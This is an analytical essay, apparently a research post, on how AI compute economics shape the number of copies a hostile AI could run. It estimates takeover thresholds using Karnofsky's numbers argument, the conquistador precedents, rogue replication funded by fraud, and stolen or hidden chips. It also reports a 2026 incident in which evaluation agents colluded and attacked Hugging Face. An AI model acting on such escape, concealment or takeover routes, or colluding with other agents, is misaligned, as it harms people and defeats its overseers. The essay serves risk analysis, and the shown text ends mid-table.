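Paying customers compete with a hostile system for the same chips, and they use more AI as it gets cheaper. Whether that competition lowers or raises the number of hostile copies depends on where the copies run, and the size of the effect depends partly on how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

### The Jevons effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that Britain would burn more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, but cheaper steam power led people to use it for more things, and the extra use outweighed the saving. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Investors apply it to AI when they argue that each cut in the price of a token will increase revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the price of a token had fallen more than 90 per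 cent since 2023, yet spending on language models had doubled since late 2025.

The argument depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in use that follows a one per cent fall in price:

ε = −(d ln Q) / (d ln p)

Here Q is the quantity people buy and p is the price. Logarithms matter because price changes in AI are so large. If a price halves and total spending stays the same, people buy twice as much. Logarithms give an elasticity of 1, which is correct for unchanged spending. Ordinary percentages would give 2, because the quantity rises by 100 per cent while the price falls by 50 per cent.

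If the elasticity ε stays constant and the price falls by a factor f, use grows by f^ε and spending by f^(ε−1), so spending rises only if ε is above 1. With an elasticity of 1.2, a tenfold price fall increases use by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16, and spending by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A customer spending $1 million a year would then spend about $1.6 million. At an elasticity of 0.8, the same customer would use about 6.3 times as many tokens and spend about $630,000.

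Fixed budgets are a reason to expect values near 1 for many buyers. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, imagines a bank with $2 million approved for reviewing contracts with AI. When the vendor cuts its price tenfold, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts, but its staff can't easily justify a bigger budget for a cheaper product. But Dubach also argues that when tokens cost almost nothing, developers design agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task.

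Investors care about spending, but the number of copies depends on compute. On the central estimates above, the price of a task falls tenfold a year, while the compute it takes falls only threefold. If the elasticity is 1, customers buy ten times as many tasks for the same money, and total compute use rises 3.3 times. Compute use rises at any elasticity above 0.48, the value at which customers buy three times as many tasks. Between 0.48 and 1, the Jevons effect therefore holds for compute even though spending falls.

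### Estimates of the elasticity

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Comparing prices with sales across models is misleading, because better models both cost more and sell more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model, so that only price and service differ. It uses 32,539 observations, each covering one seller of one model on one day. Its preferred estimate of the price elasticity of demand is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so values from about 0.7 to 1.5 are plausible. Without adjusting for differences between models, the estimate was 0.55.

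Demirer and colleagues take their estimated elasticity of 1.11 as evidence against a short-run Jevons effect, even though it is above 1. A seller that cuts its price wins customers from other sellers of the same model, and those sales add nothing to total use. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be smaller, and they think it is much smaller. OpenRouter's software also picks the seller for many customers, partly on price, so some of the response is automatic. But the estimate covers only day-to-day reactions. A firm may take months to decide how to use AI, and Demirer and colleagues accept that steady price falls over several years could raise use by much more.

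Other studies of the same marketplace reached similar results. Lisk (2026) estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 for products that each combine several models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that overall demand was inelastic, meaning an elasticity below 1. But for some cheap, fast models, people responded to lower prices by using longer contexts and making more attempts, and total use rose sharply.

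### The 2026 figures from OpenRouter and Ramp

Much larger numbers drew attention in November 2026. Token use on OpenRouter had risen 44-fold since the start of the year while spending rose 7.6-fold, according to MarketWatch figures in 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), a Taiwanese news story. That implies the average price of a token fell 83 per cent. OpenRouter calculated that the elasticity fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter, and to 1.2 so far in the fourth. It attributed the lower elasticity to buyers learning to use compute more efficiently, and said that demand for compute remained strong.

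At an elasticity of 1.2, use still grows by more than the price falls, so Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, overstated the change by describing the elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero". If it were near zero, customers would barely respond to price cuts, and spending would fall almost as fast as prices.

Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards, has data on a different group of buyers. Its customers' spending on tokens grew 42 per cent in July but only 1.5 per cent over August and September together (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said in an interview published on 18 November that "over the last two months, Jevons paradox broke". He thought models had become good enough for much of what businesses buy them for, so a smarter model added little, but he said the change might not last. Spending rose only 1.65 per cent in October, according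 to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). In the week to 15 November, however, it was 12 per cent higher than a month earlier, with customers buying 27 per cent more tokens at a price 11 per cent lower.

Spending stopped growing in those months, but Ramp's customers were still buying more tokens. With an elasticity of 1, falling prices would leave spending flat if nothing else changed. The totals also depend on a few firms, since 1 per cent of the companies account for 80 per cent of the spending on tokens. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says the heaviest users slowed their spending the most.

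### Why these ratios are not elasticities

OpenRouter's figure compares how much use grew with how much the price fell. Use also grows for reasons unrelated to price, such as new customers, better models and new products. If G is the factor by which use would have grown with no change in price, then

measured ratio = ε + ln G / ln f

Suppose the true elasticity is always 1 and use would grow 60 per cent a quarter at constant prices. If prices fall 10 per cent in one quarter, the measured ratio is 5.5. If prices halve in the next quarter, the ratio drops to 1.7. If growth at constant prices then slows to 15 per cent and prices halve again, the ratio is 1.2. These invented figures come close to OpenRouter's sequence, though the elasticity never changes.

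OpenRouter's figures for the year can't separate the two effects either. Use rose 44-fold and prices fell 5.8-fold, which gives a ratio of 2.2. That fits an elasticity of 1 if use would have grown 7.6-fold at constant prices, or Lisk's 0.78 if it would have grown 11-fold. Growth that large is plausible for a young marketplace that is still attracting customers. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) offers Anthropic's revenue, which rose 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as evidence of an elasticity well above 1. But part of that rise also came from growth that didn't depend on lower prices. The share of firms on Ramp that pay Anthropic went from 16.6 to 44.8 per cent in the year to October, and many of the new customers would have signed up at the old prices.

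The ratios also depend on the choice of price series. Tunguz calculates ratios of 4.3 for Ramp and 6.8 for OpenRouter, and reports a 43 per cent fall in price. His spending and token figures imply that the average price fell 58 per cent for both, which would make the ratios 2.8 and 4.5.

Shifts toward cheaper models lower the average price even when no seller changes a price. By late September 2026, open-weight models carried about 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 26 per cent of its spending, according to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*. At an average price of 14 cents per million tokens, open-weight models cost about 6 cents and the rest about 26 cents. Demirer and colleagues put the open-weight share at 25 per cent in December 2025. With those prices held constant, a move from 25 to 60 per cent lowers the average by a third.

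The growth of agents also looks like a strong response to a price cut. On 6 February 2026, agents passed people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter. An agent sends much of the same text to the model again at every step, and sellers charge up to 90 per cent less for text they have already processed. More agents therefore mean many more tokens at a lower average price.

A discount in 2026 came closer to an experiment, because OpenAI cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August and left the price of a third, Sol, unchanged. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, against 1.1-fold for Sol. But most of the market share that the discounted models gained came from other developers, so the response across the whole market was much smaller.

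New releases differ in whether they add to total use. In Demirer and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users almost entirely from the previous Sonnet, while Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add to total use. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which one popular coding app offered free, gained a huge share within a week without visibly reducing use of the other leading models. So cheap models can create demand, which gives some support to a long-run elasticity above the short-run estimates.

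A price elasticity of demand of about 1 over a year is a reasonable working figure, with a range of 0.7 to 1.5. Demand also grows for reasons unrelated to price, and these probably accounted for most of its growth in 2026.

### Rationing and rents

An elasticity describes how much customers would buy at a given price, but sellers do not always have enough chips to supply it. In spring 2026, when Claude users were hitting their usage limits early, Anthropic stopped some outside tools from drawing on its subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week surged to four million. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American that a flat monthly fee does not work for AI because someone who uses it ten times as heavily costs the company roughly ten times as much. He thought the companies preferred limits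 to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product.

Such limits distort the evidence on elasticity. During a shortage, sellers cap how much customers can use, so a price cut can seem to have little effect even when customers want far more. Price indices also fail to reflect the shortage, because they show no change when a subscription keeps its price but allows less use, even though each unit of use now costs more.

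Chip rents give a clearer sign of scarcity. Phillips (2026) reported on 30 November, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that the price of renting AI chips rose through 2026 while the price of tokens fell. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The H100 Neocloud Rental Index measures what specialised cloud companies charge to rent an H100, according to *AI* (2026), a Greek news story from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Tunguz says these rents rose 48 per cent over the past year, and that CoreWeave, one of these companies, charges 30 to 50 per cent more when customers renew their leases.

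The two prices can diverge because chips are only one part of what a token costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) attributes essentially all of the fall in token prices since 2020 to software and model design rather than cheaper chips. But it calculates software's share as whatever is left after accounting for hardware, so that share includes some decline in sellers' profit margins. Better software lets a seller cut the price of a token even while paying more for each hour on a chip.

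Rents rose even though Ramp's customers barely increased their spending in those months. Those customers were getting more tokens for their money, which takes more compute unless efficiency improves just as fast. They are also a small part of the demand for chips. Heim cites reports that about 60 per cent of AI companies' compute went to research and development. According to Dubach, Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, 330 times as many as two years before, for its search engine and other products as well as for paying developers.

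Rents may not keep rising, because five of the largest buyers of data-centre equipment spent $560 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and the chips they bought will add to supply. If customers' spending stays flat, those companies will have less reason to keep buying, and fleet growth would slow towards the low case of twofold a year. Strong demand raises rents first and enlarges the fleet later, as chip makers and data-centre builders catch up. The fleet's 2.5-fold yearly growth already includes the effect of past demand, so multiplying g by an elasticity would count it twice.

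### A hostile system that has to rent

For a system that pays for its compute,

cost per copy-hour = rental price of a chip-hour × chip-hours per copy-hour

At the central count of six eight-hour workers per H100-equivalent, an hour of a copy's work takes half an hour on an H100. At an invented rent of $2 an hour, that costs $1. A threefold efficiency gain over a year cuts the chip time to ten minutes and the cost to 33 cents. If the rent also rises 48 per cent, to $2.96, the cost is 49 cents. The higher rent offsets part of the efficiency gain, so the copy's work costs about half as much as before instead of a third.

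Rising demand can greatly increase the years of protection. With a fixed budget, and rents that fall as fast as chips improve, g is about 4 and a hundredfold shortfall closes in 3.3 years. If rents instead rise 48 per cent every year, g is 2 and the shortfall takes 6.5 years to close. Rents are unlikely to rise that fast for six years, but even flat rents would give a g of 3 and a wait of 4.2 years.

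A larger budget can make up the difference. Running 500,000 copies at the central count takes about 83,000 H100-equivalents, or half a per cent of the chips operating at the end of 2025. At $2 an hour each, they cost $4 million a day. So many chips may also be hard to find at any price. Tunguz quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describing cloud chips as sold out. A cloud company with a queue of known customers has little reason to lease tens of thousands of chips to a stranger.

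Competition also reduces what the system can earn. Suppose its copies sell their work for $5 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run. If the price of AI work falls tenfold in a year while the cost of running a copy only halves, each copy earns 50 cents an hour and costs 50 cents, leaving no profit to pay for new copies. This applies to work that other companies' models can do equally well. A system with a rare skill could charge more, and one that makes its money through fraud doesn't depend on the market price of AI work. Prices also can't keep falling that fast, because sellers eventually have to cover their own chip costs, and after that token prices can fall only as fast as those costs.

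### A dangerous model that customers already use

If the danger comes from a model that a developer has already deployed, rising demand adds copies. New customers lead the developer to run more of the model, buy more chips for it, or move chips to it from research. The customers pay for this, so higher rents don't stop the growth, as they would for a system with a fixed budget. If the model's share of the fleet stays constant, g stays at the central 7.5.

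This applies more to a line of models than to any single model. None of the top ten models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier, and users tend to leave a model when its successor is released. A misaligned model would therefore lose most of its running copies within about a year, unless the next version had the same goals.

Copies that work for customers are busy with customers' tasks, so the number of extra copies that could run depends on spare capacity. Ramp's data suggest that businesses leave a good deal of capacity unused at weekends. Sunday accounted for 6.3 per cent of its customers' weekly tokens in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8 per cent in late 2025. An even spread would give 14.3 per cent. Ramp's economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work. Epoch AI has asked whether there will be enough work for all the agents that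 chips could run, and any shortage of work would leave more idle chips for a hostile system that controlled the servers. However, developers can fill quiet hours with research, so idle capacity is probably much smaller than the Sunday figure suggests.

### Hardware the system already controls

Rising demand has little direct effect on a system that runs on stolen chips or has taken over a data centre, because it pays no rent. The number of copies it can run grows only as the compute needed per copy falls, by about threefold a year. When data centres are full, operators leave fewer chips idle and are more likely to notice missing capacity, but higher rents also let a system that needs money earn more from each stolen chip.

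| Where the copies run | What rising demand does | g |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips, fixed budget, rents falling 1.3-fold a year | Little, because supply keeps up | 4 |
| Rented chips, fixed budget, rents rising 48 per cent a year | Cuts the copies each dollar buys | 2 |
| A deployed line of models with a constant share of the fleet | Pays for more copies | 7.5 |
| Chips already under the system's control | Very little | 3 |

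The scarcity argument is therefore strongest for an escaped system with little money in a tight rental market. But the harder it is to rent chips, the more a system gains from stealing them, or from staying inside the developer's data centres, where customers pay for the hardware.

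## Setting the number of copies that would be a threat

The number of hostile copies matters only once it reaches the threat threshold, N*, which has no agreed value. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on American defence, treats a rogue AI as a possible state-level threat because it could combine human or superhuman thinking with the speed, reach and scale of software, and because threats might not deter it. These are good reasons to worry, but they don't determine N*, which could be anywhere from about a thousand to several hundred million, depending on the assumptions.

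### What the threshold depends on

Counting in copies adjusts for how much work each system does, but not for what that work can achieve. A hundred thousand copies that write routine software would pose little threat, while a few thousand that find security flaws no human expert could might pose a serious one.

Speed matters beyond its effect on the number of copies, because a fast agent finishes steps that must be done in order sooner than many slow agents would, which leaves people less time to respond.

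Only copies that work towards the same goal count towards N*. A million copies that each have a different aim are a nuisance, and some might help the defenders. The threshold also depends on whether the copies can act in the physical world, through machines or through people who work for them.

Finally, the number of copies needed depends on how long they have before someone stops them. If a plan needs a million person-years of work, a million copies could finish it in a year, while 100,000 would need ten. Someone would very likely notice within ten years. More copies would finish sooner, but they would need more chips and be harder to hide.

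### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In a 2022 essay in Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers whether AI systems could defeat people, leaving aside whether they would want to. By defeat he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that could invent decisive weapons or out-think any opponent. Karnofsky argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could also defeat people if there were many of them.

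He assumes that each copy can do any intellectual task that a person can do remotely from a computer. This is a demanding assumption that current models don't meet.

Karnofsky then argues that the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year on the hardware that had trained the model. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the number is that high only if the training run is enormous and each copy takes little computing power to run. For comparison, he cites the staff of Google or Intel, which is less than a thousandth of that number, and the American armed forces including reserves, which are less than a hundredth.

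The population would also grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more machines and could research ways to use compute more efficiently. Karnofsky thinks it could quickly reach billions. He suggests that copies with the skills of scientists, engineers and financial traders might build a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one, but he does not estimate how long this would take.

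The argument also depends on the copies cooperating, which Karnofsky assumes they do. He mentions that AI systems could communicate by ordinary means such as email, but communicating does not give systems a common goal. The assumption is easiest to accept for copies of one model and much less secure for models that rival companies trained separately. Karnofsky's answer to the "balance of power" objection depends on it. The objection is that if many companies and governments have AI, no single system can overpower the rest. He replies that this does not help if the systems side with one another against people, because then only the total on each side matters.

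The last step is to find hardware that people can't switch off. Karnofsky accepts that the off switch would make things harder for the AI systems, but expects a large population to get round it with help from human allies or by hiding its activity on a company's own servers. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property would be enough to house a huge population, but at today's efficiency a million copies at GPT-5's level would need a large data centre with a conspicuous electricity supply. They would run on about 170,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw around 200 megawatts at a little over a kilowatt each, including cooling. If efficiency tripled each year, the same copies would still draw more than 20 megawatts after two years.

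Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts they would be enough to prevent one. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

If all these premises hold, the conclusion is hard to avoid. A population of skilled, cooperating opponents about as large as humanity's would be a grave danger. The argument shows that hundreds of millions of copies would be enough, but not whether far fewer would be, so Karnofsky's figure belongs at the top of the range for N*.

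### Conquests by a few hundred people

Small groups have sometimes seized large territories. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a post by Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts, describes three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within two years overthrew the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, took the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

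Kokotajlo argues that a conqueror doesn't need more power than everyone else combined. He thinks the Europeans had better weapons, but that weapons alone can't explain their conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He attributes the rest to the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. So he argues that an AI might need only a moderate advantage over its opponents, and no miraculous technology.

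The usual objection is that smallpox and other diseases from Europe killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, and that Pizarro arrived during both a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He is not a historian and presents the cases as only suggestive. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that reading several histories had not changed his overall opinion.

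The bigger difficulty for setting N* is that Cortés won with far more than 500 people. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spanish were roughly 1 per cent of the attacking force. These cases therefore support a threshold of about a thousand copies only if the copies can recruit a hundred times as many people to fight for them.

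The ratio of invaders to population may be a better guide than the number of invaders. If the Aztec empire had 5 million people, Cortés landed with one man for every 10,000. The same ratio in a world of 8 billion people gives 800,000 copies. Pizarro's 168 men against, say, 10 million Incas would give about 130,000. This method is crude, because the ratio may not stay the same as the territory grows, but it is fairer than equating 500 men with 500 copies.

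The Aztecs and Incas had never met Europeans and misjudged what they would do, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades. Modern states also watch each other and can ask for help. But an AI would not have to cross an ocean, and it could talk to millions of potential allies at once.

### The route through AI research

A hostile system might not need to confront people at first. It could use its copies to do AI research and design more capable successors that shared its goals. The number of copies can then be compared with the number of people who do that research now. Epoch AI puts the staff of all the frontier companies at about 10,000, only some of whom are researchers. A system with 10,000 copies, each as good as one of those employees, could in principle match the research workforce of the whole industry.

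N* includes only copies that have the dangerous capability in question. Anthropic's 30,000 research and engineering agents already exceed this threshold in number, but they do not count towards it because they cannot do the whole of a researcher's job.

Matching the industry's labour may also fall short. A hostile system that progresses as fast as its competitors never overtakes them, and it has fewer chips for experiments. To get ahead it needs more copies, and here the returns diminish. Researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. Economists often describe this by assuming that the rate of progress is proportional to

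N^λ

where N is the number of researchers and λ lies between 0 and 1. To progress ten times as fast as 10,000 people, the system needs 10,000 × 10^(1/λ) copies:

| λ | Copies needed for tenfold progress |
|---|---|
| 1 (no loss from working in parallel) | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 million |
| 0.3 | 22 million |

No one has measured λ for AI researchers. It could be lower than for people, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies may try fewer approaches to a problem than a thousand people would. It could also be higher, because copies don't have careers to protect or colleagues to train, and Epoch AI notes that digital workers could share what each of them learns.

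### Steps that copies can't do side by side

Diminishing returns also apply outside research. Suppose a plan involves 1,000 years of work for one copy, plus six months of steps that must happen one after another, such as gaining someone's trust or waiting for a delivery. With N copies it takes

time = 0.5 + 1,000 / N years

A thousand copies would finish in a year and a half, and 10,000 in about seven months. Raising the number to a million would save only another five weeks, so a hostile system with 10,000 copies might be almost as dangerous as one with a million.

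Diminishing returns from extra copies are usually an objection to the claim that huge numbers of copies are dangerous, and they do weaken Karnofsky's case. But they also weaken the argument that scarce computing power protects people, because if the millionth copy adds almost nothing, preventing it from running gives little protection. Diminishing returns favour the defenders only when the steps that must be done in sequence are slow enough to give people time to notice and respond.

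Many tasks in a takeover would also be easy to divide among copies. Copies would rarely need to finish defrauding or persuading one person before starting on another, so ten times as many copies could approach nearly ten times as many people. Faster copies can shorten sequential steps that consist of thinking, but they can't make concrete set or a shipment arrive sooner.

### Rogue populations

METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents spread without anyone controlling them, examined how large a population of such agents could become. It found no decisive barrier to their reaching the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people by earning money from cybercrime, buying or renting chips and spreading across hidden clusters. A population of that size would not necessarily be able to take over.

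If the system made $100 million a year from fraud and rented H100s at $2 an hour, it could keep about 5,700 of them running all year. At six copies per H100-equivalent, that is about 34,000 copies at GPT-5's level. A million copies would cost about $2.9 billion a year, which would be hard to steal and spend without attracting attention.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the better-known forecast of that name, Ånestrand (2025) imagines what such a population would do. In the story, rogue AIs number about 100,000 by November 2026, a million in early 2027, after a more capable model leaks, and 1.7 million by mid-2027. They cause serious damage, and governments can't remove them all without shutting down most data centres.

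Yet the 1.7 million don't take over, partly because they pursue different goals. In Ånestrand's story, 70 per cent of the first 100,000 earn money, 20 per cent fight cyberwars that states began, 7 per cent have assorted other aims and 3 per cent try to cause destruction. Only that last group, about 3,000 copies, would count towards a threshold for a destructive plot, and not all of those cooperate. The decisive event is the escape of a single, far more capable system, which copies itself and starts building its successor.

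The scenario shows only what one careful writer finds plausible. One reader, commenting on *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline* on LessWrong, thought it underrated how much rogue AIs would gain by winning human followers. The reply was that AIs near human level would need too much compute to number more than a few million. If so, scarce compute would keep the population well below Karnofsky's hundreds of millions, though not necessarily below N*.

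One real case can be compared with these figures. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an evaluation contacted one another, which the company had not intended, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports these numbers from a review by METR and Redwood Research. If each agent did the work of 0.4 to 4 people, as GPT-5 would on METR's tasks, the 700 were equivalent to between 280 and 2,800 copies that each do the work of one person.

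This was far from a takeover. The agents were trying to get a better result on a test, and did not seek lasting control over people, money or territory. They ran on OpenAI's hardware, which the company could switch off, and they harmed one organisation. The episode shows that several hundred agents can join in an unauthorised attack without a person organising them. About two in five stayed out, so the number of agents running can differ from the number taking part.

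### Hands, chips and power

Another objection is that copies have no bodies, so no number of them could guard a building or repair a generator. Karnofsky replies in Cold Takes that AI systems could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and pay for what they needed. He also expects people to give AI control over many vehicles, robots and weapons because it would be profitable. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between two groups of people in which one group's AI advisers end up in charge.

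These replies are reasonable, but each replaces the limit on copies with another limit. Human allies can be caught or change their minds, and the number of robots depends on factories. A hostile system with many copies but few robots or human helpers would gain little from more copies. If that shortage is the binding constraint, it protects people, and scarce compute adds little protection.

The constraint is most severe if the system has to survive without people. Chips fail, and making replacements takes specialised factories, chemicals, machine tools and a steady electricity supply. As a rough guess, 2 or 3 million people work in chipmaking and about 20 million in the electricity industry, not counting mines, transport and construction. AI data centres use only a small part of the world's electricity, so a system that kept only what it needed might manage with far fewer workers. But those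 workers would need bodies, so the system would also need millions of capable robots.

An AI takeover wouldn't have to start with enough copies to replace people. The Spanish didn't replace the farmers and builders of Mexico and Peru, and for a time they ruled Peru through Inca emperors. An AI that controlled a government or a few large companies could leave people running the power stations. The figure of 20 million or more is therefore an estimate of the number of copies needed to replace people, and far fewer might be able to control them.

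### A few very capable systems

Counting copies can also mislead if one system is much more capable than the rest. A thousand average chess players who consult one another will probably still lose to a grandmaster. If the dangerous capability depends on insight, adding ordinary copies can't make up for the lack of it, and a handful of copies of a system that has it could be a threat.

Scarce compute can still offer some protection against a more capable model, because such a model usually needs more compute per copy. The protection depends on the total compute that an attempt requires, N* × c. Suppose a better model needs ten times as much compute per copy but a hundredth as many copies. An attempt then takes a tenth of the compute, and at the central growth factor of 7.5, the protection lasts 1.1 fewer years. If the better model needed a tenth as many copies, the total compute would not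 change.

For a system far beyond human ability, N* could be so low that scarce compute offers no protection. A threshold in the thousands or millions makes sense only for copies that are roughly as capable as skilled people, though perhaps faster and better at cooperating. Defenders of the scarcity argument usually assume copies like these.

### The anchors compared

Each anchor below gives a number of copies and the hardware needed to run them, assuming a model at GPT-5's level and six copies per H100-equivalent. A model with more dangerous capabilities would probably need more hardware per copy at first.

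| Anchor | Copies | H100-equivalents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conquistador's landing force | About 1,000 | 170 | The copies out-think their opponents and recruit a hundred times as many people |
| Staff of the frontier AI companies | 10,000 | 1,700 | The route runs through AI research, and each copy equals an employee |
| Pizarro's and Cortés's ratios, applied to the world | 130,000 to 800,000 | 22,000 to 130,000 | Small forces scale with the population they conquer |
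| Tenfold faster AI research | 100,000 to 22 million | 17,000 to 3.7 million | Experiments don't run short of compute |
| The world's largest employer | 2.1 million | 350,000 | The attempt needs an organisation of that size |
| Making chips and power without people | 20 million or more | 3.3 million or more | People no longer cooperate, and there are enough robots |
| Karnofsky's population | 300 million | 50 million | The copies win by outnumbering and out-resourcing people |

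Karnofsky's population of AI copies would need three times the world's computing fleet at the end of 2025, while a population the size of the frontier companies' staff would need about a ten-thousandth of that fleet.

### A low, a middle and a high threshold

A sensible low value for N* is 10,000. This assumes that the copies are as capable as the staff of the AI companies, and that they can either work covertly through AI research or recruit people very skillfully. Values nearer a thousand are possible, but only if the copies have a clear advantage over their human opponents, in which case their number is no longer the main concern.

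The middle value is 1 million copies. This is close to the number Cortés's ratio implies, the number needed to make research ten times faster at λ = 0.5, and half the staff of the world's largest employer. These figures measure different things and none is strong evidence, so the middle value could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

A reasonable high value is 100 million, which lies between the number needed to run the chip and power industries and Karnofsky's 300 million. It fits the view that AI systems would get little help from people and would have to overpower them through sheer numbers. The world's AI chips could run about that many copies at GPT-5's level, so even a system that controlled all of them would only just reach this threshold.

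All three values assume that defenders have no more AI of their own than they do now.

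## Comparing what defenders and a rogue AI gain

The thresholds of 10,000, 1 million and 100 million copies don't change as copies get cheaper. But the developers, governments and companies that would try to stop a hostile system can run cheaper copies too. If they use more AI each year, the hostile system may need more copies each year to succeed.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose a hostile system controls 1 per cent of the world's compute and defenders control the rest. If the compute per copy falls tenfold, the hostile system can run ten times as many copies, but so can the defenders, and it still has 1 per cent of the total. In the formula for the number of copies, with h for the hostile system and d for the defenders:

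N_h / N_d = (s_h × C / c) / (s_d × C / c) = s_h / s_d

The size of the fleet (C) and the compute per copy (c) cancel, so the ratio depends only on each side's share of the chips. If this ratio decides the outcome, reducing the compute per copy makes no difference, and the hostile system can improve its position only by getting a larger share.

Whether the threshold is a ratio or a fixed number matters a great deal. One per cent of the chips operating at the end of 2025 could run about a million copies at GPT-5's level, which already equals the middle threshold, but the defenders would have 99 times as many copies.

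The ratio is the right measure when the outcome depends only on each side's effort relative to the other's. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives financial trading, lawsuits and competition for an audience as examples. Some theories of war make the same assumption. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) cites a definition in which an attacker who needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defences faces a balance of 3 to 1. This implies that $6 million of forces would beat $2 million of defences.

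In a contest like this, the threshold N* rises with the defenders' numbers. If their copies multiply by g_d each year and the hostile system's by g_h, the years of protection become

T = ln(N*/N₀) / ln(g_h / g_d)

where N* is the threshold at the start. If both sides grow at the same rate, the gap never closes. If hostile copies grow 7.5-fold a year and defenders' copies only fourfold, a tenfold gap closes in 3.7 years, compared with 1.1 years if the threshold had stayed fixed.

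### Harms that need a fixed amount of work

Some harms require a fixed amount of work, such as the research to design a new weapon, no matter how many copies the defenders run. As copies get cheaper to run, AI systems with an ever smaller share of the world's compute could cause these harms.

Suppose a hostile system has 10,000 copies, defenders have 1 million copies working on defence, and both numbers grow 7.5-fold a year. One harm takes 100,000 copy-years of work (a copy-year is one copy working for a year). Another requires winning a contest, which the hostile system can do only if it has at least one copy for every ten defending copies.

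| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile copies | 10,000 | 75,000 | 560,000 | 4.2 million |
| Defending copies | 1 million | 7.5 million | 56 million | 420 million |
| Hostile copies per 100 defending copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time to do 100,000 copy-years of work with that many hostile copies | 10 years | 16 months | 9 weeks | 9 days |

If the system starts work at once and adds copies as they become available, it finishes the 100,000 copy-years in about 18 months without ever winning the contest. This estimate is based on copies dividing the work perfectly, so any steps that must happen in sequence would add time.

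Someone who buys AI work benefits from the whole fall in its price, which Gundlach and colleagues put at a factor of 5 to 10 per year. A harm that needs $100 million of AI work today would cost $800,000 after three years at the slower rate and $100,000 at the faster one. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that the tasks models do today cost so little that, if any of them were catastrophic, the amount of inference they took would hardly matter. The commenter thinks models are still far from being able to do catastrophic tasks.

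Defenders can sometimes prevent a fixed-work harm by doing a fixed amount of work themselves, such as repairing a weakness before anyone exploits it. The two sides are then in a race, so their relative numbers matter again. In the example, defenders have 100 times as many copies, so they finish first if prevention takes less than 10 million copy-years, which is 100 times the work needed for the harm. But they have to know what to protect and start in time. For some harms, there may be no practical prevention. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one.

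### When both sides grow together

Equal growth on both sides can still change who wins. Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with a simple model of software security. A program contains F flaws, and attackers and defenders each search for them at random. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker's effort is enough to find A flaws and the defender's enough to find D, the expected number of usable flaws is

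A × (1 − D / F)

as long as neither A nor D is greater than F. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and the attacker's effort is always 1 per cent of the defender's:

| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
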